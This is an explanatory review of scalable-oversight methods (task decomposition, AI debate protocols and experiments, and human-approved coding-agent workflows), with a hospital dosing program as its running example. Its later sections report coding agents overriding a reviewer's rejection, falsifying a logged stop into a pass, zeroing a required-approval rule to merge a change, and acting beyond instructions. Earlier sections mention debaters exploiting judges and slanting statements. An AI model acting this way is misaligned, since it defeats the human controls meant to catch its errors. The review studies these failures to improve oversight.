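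Keeping the parts separate can lower accuracy even when the questions are easy to split. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It got 81.8% right when it answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, compared with 86.0% when it reasoned step by step in a single response. But with separate subquestions, the written reasoning was a better guide to how the model reached its answer. A misleading hint in the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 11.3, and errors planted in the reasoning changed the final answer more often. This helps a checker, who can do little with reasoning that didn't affect the answer.

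### From good parts to a good whole

All of these methods rely on the assumption that good parts add up to a good whole. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, call this the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis and show how it can fail. In their example, an AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three harmless functions, which ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant on everybody's list, and book a table. The agent causes no problem if it finds the shared restaurant and then books it. If it books a table at every restaurant anyone likes and only then looks for the shared one, the group still gets its dinner, but many other restaurants hold tables that nobody will use.

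The dosing program that capped a dose and then rounded it up past the cap had the same kind of fault.

Mai and colleagues nevertheless propose training a very capable model, the planner, to split problems and recombine the parts. A human-level AI system that people have trained to share their values solves and judges the parts, and a separate program checks whether the complete solution is correct. The planner's reward is the score for correctness plus the scores for the parts. They argue that this makes cheating harder because every part has to pass inspection. But the needless bookings pass every inspection, and a program that checks only for a table at a restaurant everyone likes would also accept a solution that includes them.

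Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they have tested. Developers can restrict how the planner combines parts, which for the dosing software might mean always putting the cap last. They can keep the parts fairly large, because very small parts push the difficult logic into the combining step, which nobody judges. And the planner can write a summary of the complete solution for the human-level system to assess, although the summary may leave out what matters. The paper is the roadmap for a larger project, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, which aims to train such a planner. The project's central questions include whether good parts give a good whole and whether the planner will learn to exploit its reward.

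Combining the answers is even harder when they are uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. The probabilities would be dependent if, for example, three people each checked part of the drug table against the same outdated handbook. Researchers studying debate have found a related problem called obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step.

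### A million steps, and 8,316 small judgements

The most impressive result for decomposition so far comes from a puzzle where combining the parts is trivial. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to a fairly small language model and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

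They did it by having the system sample answers for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). If *p* is 0.99, a million-move run without voting would contain about 10,000 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes would make about 34% of runs perfect, and requiring a lead of four would make about 99% perfect.

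Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of getting the right answer from 40% to about 17%. If a model's most common answer for a drug's maximum dose is wrong, voting will therefore tend to select that wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the split themselves, and they describe finding good splits automatically as an open problem. Moves in the puzzle simply follow one another, so splitting it into tiny parts does no harm. In the dosing software, much of the danger lies in how the parts fit together, so Mai and colleagues' preference for larger parts makes more sense.

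Splitting a question also doesn't supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that it instead helps models say "I don't know", which is useful to a checker. The paper's main experiments used splits that people had verified, and automatic splitting was less dependable in weaker models.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of requirements to grade work rather than to produce it. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, so the task for each paper was split into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could judge each one in under 15 minutes. The resulting trees contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, about 416 per paper. An AI judge graded the items one at a time for about $66 per attempt. In a separate test against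 expert graders, the judge had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49.

This is close to what the pharmacist needs, and it shows that people can split the job of evaluating a large technical project into small judgements. But each tree took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the original paper who already knew what a correct result looked like. Starace and colleagues also built the trees on the principle that meeting all the smaller requirements means meeting the larger one. An author can make that roughly true for a finished paper, but people writing a tree for new software would have to foresee how the parts might interact.

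Evidence from tasks with clear answers may not carry over to other work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for rewarding individual reasoning steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, while open-ended work often lacks checkable steps. The review says it is too early to rank step-level rewards, debate and recursive reward modelling for deployed AI agents.

### Checking scientific claims

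Scientific papers are a natural place to try decomposition, because AI systems now write them faster than people can check them. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI systems detect only 21% of errors in manuscripts. It proposes "verification cascades", in which a claim's standing depends on how deeply people or AI systems have checked it. A reader could then tell a claim that had passed a quick check from one whose data somebody had reanalysed.

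Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that prose is part of what makes arguments hard to check. An author turns a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into readable text, and every reviewer has to reconstruct the network before checking it. Ma suggests that authors also publish the network as a "blueprint" that marks which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. The idea comes from mathematics, where teams split a long theorem into small statements that different people can prove. Claims outside mathematics usually can't be proved, so Ma aims only to make arguments easier to inspect. Ma has built a prototype, and the time it saves every later reader is meant to outweigh the extra work for authors.

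However, a blueprint leaves out any assumption its author never noticed, just as the hospital's specification left out the kidney adjustment. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* addresses hidden assumptions with explicit criteria for whether a split is complete and an "ensemble decomposition" meant to reduce the bias of the model that does the splitting. It proposes experiments in mathematics and biology to test the scheme.

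*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tested a system on the simpler task of marking 718 claims from molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy as supported or refuted by the published literature. The system searches for evidence, adds it to a structured record outside the model's working text, and decides whether to search again. Keeping this record worked better than letting the evidence pile up in the model's input, and the results also depended on what the system stored in the record. Using a judge trained to read the record and decide when to stop worked better than running a fixed number of rounds.

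The system uses recursion to gather evidence rather than to split the claim, but the result supports writing intermediate findings down where something else can check them. The researchers could score the system because experts had already settled all 718 claims. A new discovery has no entry in an expert database, so its checkers would have to judge for themselves whether the record was complete.

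## Debate: two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides

Recursive decomposition needs an answer to every question in its tree, whereas debate follows a single path, chosen by two AI systems rewarded for opposite verdicts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that both methods end with something small enough for a person to check.

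The game has five rules:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train each to win as often as possible.

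After training, the developers can skip the debate and use only the answers, because a system that has learned that its rival will expose a bad answer should give a good one straight away. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it, and they say only experiments can show where that holds.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday as an example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't respond to Bali by proposing Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best choice, and a debater who switches answers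 loses.

The judge never hears most of what bears on the question. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one line through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a master's move is good, but can count the score after two masters have played the game out. The evidence depends on the debaters' skill, though. If the debater arguing against a bad answer misses the best objection, the judge will approve the answer even after an orderly debate.

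Irving and colleagues make the argument more precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Three of its classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the problems where a computer can check a "yes" answer in a reasonable time once somebody supplies the evidence. Filling in a giant sudoku may be very hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.
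- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the winner of a Go position under a limit on moves is one, because the computer can try the continuations one at a time and reuse the same memory.

Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time. It can settle questions in P by itself. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence and the judge checks it, they can settle questions in NP. Adding a second system that attacks the answer lets the judge settle questions of the form "is there a claim that no reply defeats?" If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right verdict on any question in PSPACE. Some of these questions appear to need exponentially more computation than the judge can do.

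For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below some 100-digit number. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting one from the other gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 330 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number.

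The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power that never make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. In their own, much smaller experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to name its false digit in advance.

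In the digit experiment, the debaters could not misreport pixels, and the judge was a classifier with no prior beliefs about the digits. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters said, or fail to follow a long technical exchange. They also worried that two debaters that had both become honest during training may lose the ability to refute a lie, after which lying would be rewarded again.

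### The pounds error in a debate

At the hospital, the AI system that wrote the dosing program would defend it, another would criticise it, and the chief pharmacist would judge. The critic might first claim that a child of 20 kilograms gets 440 milligrams of a drug when the correct dose is 200. The defender replies that the calculator multiplies the weight by ten, as the specification requires. The critic accepts this but says the calculator receives the number 44. The defender insists that the entry form sends kilograms. The critic then points to one line of the form's code that labels the number as pounds.

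The pharmacist doesn't program, but can read the word "pounds" or ask an engineer about that one line. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange about a change to a large program. That exchange ends with the judge checking which version of a library is in use.

If each exchange halves the code in dispute, 15 exchanges can narrow 20,000 lines to one. Checking the same program through a tree of 20-line questions took 1,000 answers. This reduction depends entirely on the critic correctly identifying which half contains the fault.

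As with the tree of questions, the missing kidney adjustment comes up only if the pharmacist asks whether every child gets a safe dose. A critic that knows about kidney disease can then point out the omission, and the pharmacist can confirm it in a handbook. Debate has an advantage here over an audit against the specification, because the critic wins by finding any fault that matters, including one in the specification itself.

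### When nobody can find the faulty step

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always tell which half is wrong, but real debaters have limited computing power and often can't. In *Debate Update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but not obfuscated arguments, which often let a dishonest debater hide a fatal error. They thought this problem might also limit iterated amplification.

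Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with another question about primes. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest one can only guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten more, and the honest one has to guess again. If only one claim in ten is false at each level, an opponent who guesses through six levels finds the error once in a million debates.

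Something similar could happen with the dosing program. Suppose the defender sorts all possible patients into thousands of groups by age, weight and combination of drugs, and claims that every group gets safe doses. The critic may have good statistical evidence that some group gets unsafe doses. But if it can't tell which group, it has nothing to show the pharmacist, and a judge who sees only one plausible claim at a time will side with the defender.

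One solution is to make the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), this gives the debater with the correct answer the better expected result, even with limited computing time. But it requires a lot of writing. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible because an argument that is short for an AI system can be so long in human-readable form that the system couldn't produce it.

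### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate still splits the answer into smaller claims, but the critic no longer has to find the false one. One debater, the prover, defends the answer and does the splitting. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and splits the claim further. At the last level, a person judges the claim.

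The prover earns a reward equal to the estimator's error if it correctly named the error's direction, and loses that amount otherwise. At the last level, the error is the gap between the estimator's figure and the human verdict. At earlier levels, it is the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and the answer that follows from its estimates for the claim's parts. The rewards grow from level to level, so an estimator that gives false figures early on is penalized later, when its figures stop agreeing with each other or with the human judge.

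Suppose the prover makes ten claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but rules out all ten being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. This averages to zero, so the prover can't gain by hiding an error that it can't find either. The prover also gains at the start if the estimator's first guess supports its answer, so over many questions it does better by answering correctly.

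Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can withstand false arguments, on average over the questions. However, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 with three claims and over a billion with ten, so in practice each split has to be small.

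To win, an honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim it makes, and its argument must be stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, for some small number ρ. The estimator can defeat a correct but unstable argument by putting a little doubt on every part. The method therefore rejects some true answers to keep out false ones. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability wrongly.

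Software is a hard case for this method. If a program has 30 components and works only when all of them do, ρ is 30. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should instead supply so many tests that the case still holds if any one of them is in doubt. That would suit a claim that the program gives the right dose to nearly all children, but the hospital wants to know that it does so for every child, and a single exception would make that claim false. For arguments in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and using debate for the rest.

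### Letting the critic object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors in the parts would overturn it, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and they continue with that part until a person can judge it.

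Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support some assumption. If she claims that 66 do, but most of the 99 don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she claims that exactly 50 do, a single error is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only one in 50. Under the new rules she would lose with the second argument even if she were right about all 50 papers. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right.

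In this protocol, ρ again measures sensitivity. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so over 200 debates Bob would have about a 96% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every part of a three-level tree would take 970,299 human judgements.

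The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate: they hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the parts support the whole, and doesn't have to know or even estimate which claim is false. But Alice still needs an argument of low sensitivity and must know the answer to every part, and the judge at the bottom must be right. With a limit of ρ = 4, the defender of the 30-component dosing program would lose even if the program were perfect. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses people only as a source of verdicts needs on the order of ρ^*d* verdicts, so none can do much better. Neither paper tests its protocol on real AI systems.

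Even a debate that always produced the right verdict could mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for other reasons. A system defending the dosing program might pick all its true examples from one company's drugs and leave the pharmacist with a better opinion of that company. In their mathematical model, a debater slants each statement too slightly to lose the debate, but the information hidden in these slants can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for slants that persist over several rounds, which limits the hidden information but does not eliminate it.

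### Debate against one-sided advice

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for an answer, with no opponent. Many studies assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant argued for the answer it considered correct. In *open* consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer.

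*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) compares debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic's job was to help it check the answer rather than reveal hidden evidence. The researchers scored the judge by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answers themselves.

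| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score, consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
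| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The first gain came partly from the wording of the judge's instructions and shrank to 7.3 points when they were simplified. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

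The researchers conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given only the problem and the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's assessment instead of testing it. It isn't enough for the stronger model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in all five pairings and debate helped in only three. However, five pairings is a small sample, and the three where debate helped were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

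Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rounds, the judge's score in the three successful pairings hardly changed, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts stayed the same. The researchers suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. The later rounds might still be useful for training debaters, which the experiment didn't test.

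That procedure is close to an audit, with the critic as the auditor and the judge as the person who acts on the report. The result is therefore better evidence for adding an audit than for the long exchanges that Irving and colleagues had in mind. It also shows that, for an audit to be useful, the auditor has to be better at finding faults than the pharmacist, and the pharmacist has to look into each reported fault instead of trusting the report. The hospital could test both in advance with programs whose faults it already knows. It would also do well to use a different model as auditor, because the critics in the experiment shared a model with the system they criticised, and when they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer.

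### Human judges and AI judges

The judges in those experiments were all AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human ones. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

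Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When groups voted after reading a debate, giving more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. In the pooled data from individual and group judges, 75% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident, so a hospital that acted on those alone would need another way to settle the rest.

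Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate added little for the larger models because they already knew most of the facts. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than people were after their gain, so the results are no reason to replace AI judges with people on questions like these. They do suggest that debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

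The same risk appeared when AI judges discussed a debate among themselves. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges with the correct view abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong view corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using different models. The researchers wrote the debated statements themselves and had no experts verify them. Choosing between two short statements is also much easier than judging 20,000 lines of code.

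Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that used debate for its original purpose, as a training method. In one, debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Debate compared with other methods

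In the 2025 experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues, every oversight method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the four games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and war games. Debate had the highest success rate in nested oversight, where each system in a chain supervises a stronger one, when the games were compared at the same gap in Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players). But the overseer has a different task in each game, so this result doesn't show that debate would be the best way to check a given program.

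None of these experiments compares debate with recursive decomposition or staged checks on the same tasks with the same budget. Researchers could do this with the dosing software by planting known faults in several versions of the program and giving pharmacists equal time to find them with each method. They would need different kinds of faults, since debate should be good at catching faults that a critic can point to, while a gate at the design stage should be good at catching mismatched units.

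*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a related question, whether several small checks are better than one large one. In its model, a person questions an AI system's claim piece by piece and accepts it only if every check passes. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time would accept a true claim after 20 checks only about 67% of the time. In an example of multiplying tables of numbers, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort does not. Zhang and colleagues assumed how demanding each check would be for a person, and their simulations used only AI systems.

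## A coding workflow with a human approval at every stage

Debate and recursive decomposition exist mostly as experiments, but some programmers already use something close to staged checking in their daily work. In spec-driven development, developers and a coding agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. The agent works from those documents instead of from the chat. The practice is barely a year old. GitHub released its open-source Spec Kit in September 2025, and Amazon's Kiro, a code editor built around specifications, followed in November (Hartman, 2026, *Introducing Consort*). Practitioners report that agents behave more reliably this way and that planning and review take more work, but Abdo and Brom point out that most of the evidence comes from companies that make the tools.

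Abdo and Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, designed a workflow for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a human approves every stage. In November 2026 they published an analysis of the logs from nine features, each a self-contained addition to a project.

### One feature, from decision to archive

Suppose the hospital has discovered the missing kidney adjustment and uses this workflow to add it to the dosing program. The chief pharmacist starts the first stage, and the agent interviews them, asking one question per message. The agent then writes a decision record containing a single decision, to reduce doses according to a blood test of kidney function. The record also lists the alternatives the pharmacist rejected, the consequences of the decision, and an observable event that should reopen it, such as a new dosing guideline.

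Before the pharmacist gets the record, a subagent reviews it. The subagent is a separate run of the model with its own instructions, and it can read files but not change them. It works through a fixed list of defects for that stage. For example, a decision record fails if it contains two decisions. The subagent labels each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The main agent fixes the blocking ones and passes the rest to the pharmacist, who must approve the record in words before the next stage may start.

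The specification, the plan and the task list go through the same two checks. The agent must cite a source it has opened for every technical claim in the specification, including the claim that the hospital's database stores kidney test results. The reviewer looks for claims without a source and for subjective criteria, such as "the warning should be clear". The plan lists the files that will change and gives each step its own test. The reviewer checks that the steps can be done in the order listed and that they cover every criterion in the specification. The task list breaks the plan into tasks for an agent that has seen nothing else, so the reviewer rejects a task like "choose a suitable cut-off", which leaves a medical decision to a programmer.

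Once the pharmacist has approved the task list, the main agent becomes the orchestrator and hands each task to a new subagent, the executor. The task for the dose calculator might let the executor change two files, the calculator and its tests. The executor may not install anything, must stop when in doubt, and must record any other faults it notices without fixing them. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator lists the files in the project folder, with their sizes and dates, and compares this list with the one from the start of the round. If a file has changed that was not declared in a completed task, the work should stop. In the last stage, the agent archives the documents and proposes lessons for a memory file for use in building later features.

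### Results from nine features

The study covers all nine features that Abdo and Brom ran from 11 September to late October 2026, after the workflow had reached its final form. Four were software, including a numerical solver in Fortran and a video-analysis program. The others were two book revisions, two pieces of preparation for a research article, and the paper about the study itself. The nine task lists contained 581 tasks, and the agents completed 288 of them. Five of the features were finished.

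Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. They also ran no features without the controls for comparison, so we can't tell from what the checks recorded which problems they prevented.

Reviewer reports survive from four projects and cover 20 documents. First reviews found a blocking defect in 15 of them, including all four specifications and all four task lists. The most common defects were technical claims without a source, subjective criteria, and tests that could not run as written. Nobody confirmed that these defects were real, and the reviewer may have been too eager to find them. Its instructions describe finding nothing wrong as the usual outcome, but that happened in only 5 of its 111 reports. Still, a person can quickly confirm that a test doesn't run, and fixing it in the task list is easier than discovering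 the problem halfway through execution.

The executor mostly kept to its files. In 247 block checks, the orchestrator recorded undeclared changes 11 times:

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
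| The executor, which ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

### An orchestrator that judged its own checks

All of these figures come from the orchestrator, which listed the files, compared the lists, wrote the verdict and decided whether to stop. Abdo and Brom can't repeat the comparisons because the orchestrator saved its lists only for whole rounds. When they read all 247 entries, they found more undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. At least three times, it also took a new starting list that already included changes made outside any task, so later checks could not detect them.

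The clearest failure came in one of the book revisions. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took their vague reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the orchestrator had edited the tasks and sent them to the executor without asking anyone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) would call this an advisory review, because the work could continue even after the reviewer rejected it.

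The authors later objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old figures. This caused an undeclared change at the next block check, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the stop to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log. The work continued anyway, and the orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later.

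An orchestrator could behave this way without hidden aims, because an agent that has to finish a list of tasks and also decides whether to halt them will tend to settle unclear cases in favour of continuing. The authors made this worse by asking for changes mid-round, which the workflow had no procedure for. The false alarms from the cloud storage also made it worse, since any checker that sees mostly false alarms has a reason to discount the next one.

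The executor had an easier job because it had one task, a list of permitted files and little to interpret. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Yubin Qu and colleagues which suggests that such a list helps. Across 76 scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what was in and out of scope, and in none when it did.

### Rules, plans and locked controls

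Hartman distinguishes three ways of making an agent follow a rule. Suppose the hospital wants to stop its agent from weakening the tests for the dose calculator. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents may modify their own tests.

- **Persuasion.** The hospital writes "do not change the tests" in the agent's instructions. The agent can read the rule and still break it.
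- **Structure prepared in advance.** The pharmacist approves a careful specification and a plan that lists the tests, and the hospital then trusts the agent to carry them out. The agent knows better what to do, but nothing stops it from doing something else.
- **Controls the agent cannot edit.** The agent has no permission to change the test files, and a separate program runs them and refuses to continue if one fails. Proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows, are a strict version of this.

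By this classification, Abdo and Brom's workflow relies almost entirely on persuasion. Claude Code itself restricts the reviewer to read-only tools, but even the human approval depends on the model, which marks a document as approved after the user agrees. The pilot on scope shows that persuasion has some value, but an agent with many rules usually breaks some of them. On the ANCHOR benchmark, which Abdo and Brom cite, the best system kept 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed on every scored item.

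Hartman's own framework, Consort, uses locked controls throughout. An ordinary program selects the next step, people approve each stage, and tests run against a copy of a real database. Hartman expects this to produce code that is easier to maintain, but has so far only registered a plan to test that.

Better evidence comes from *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), in which agents translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. All 14 runs started from the same specification and plan. In 11 of them, one agent translated and another reviewed, for up to five cycles. Eight of those 11 used a system that counted each agent's steps and cut it off at a limit, and no agent exceeded it. In the other three, the limit was stated only in the prompt. Agents frequently exceeded it, and one took 67 steps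 against a limit of 30. The two systems differed in other ways too, so this is not a clean test of how much enforcing the limit improves efficiency, but it does show that an agent may ignore a step limit in its instructions.

Dhruv and colleagues used the same approach for human approval. Agents could read the file of approvals, but only people were to write in it, and a program would not open a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for approval. This limit makes the agents wait, which prevents the ever-growing queue of unread work that *The End of Code Review* predicts.

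A locked control can still test the wrong thing. Dhruv and colleagues counted a translated file as verified if it reproduced the old program's results and if deliberately altering the file changed those results. One file in the old program defined four levels of numerical precision. Four runs translated these as plain whole numbers instead of number types, and one of those runs used the wrong whole numbers. All four passed every test because the rest of the new code didn't use the definitions. A physicist who read the file might have noticed the mistakes, which is a reason to keep human approval after an automatic check.

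### Approvals submitted by an agent

A workflow that requires human approval also has to verify that a person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this failed at Bashi AI, a London start-up that writes software for credit analysis. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once through a personal GitHub account. Before a change could enter the main version of the product, it had to pass an automatic test and be approved from an account other than its author's.

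From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced the rule without exception, and all 263 changes that entered the main version (not counting automatic updates) complied. But 71 of them had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Neither GitHub nor Manji recorded which approvals were which, so the company can't say how many changes nobody looked at.

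The agents' access to this account caused a worse problem before October, because the account could also change the rule. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Whether an agent can edit a control therefore depends on the agent's permissions as much as on the control. Written instructions did not reliably stop the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two changes. Of 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text.

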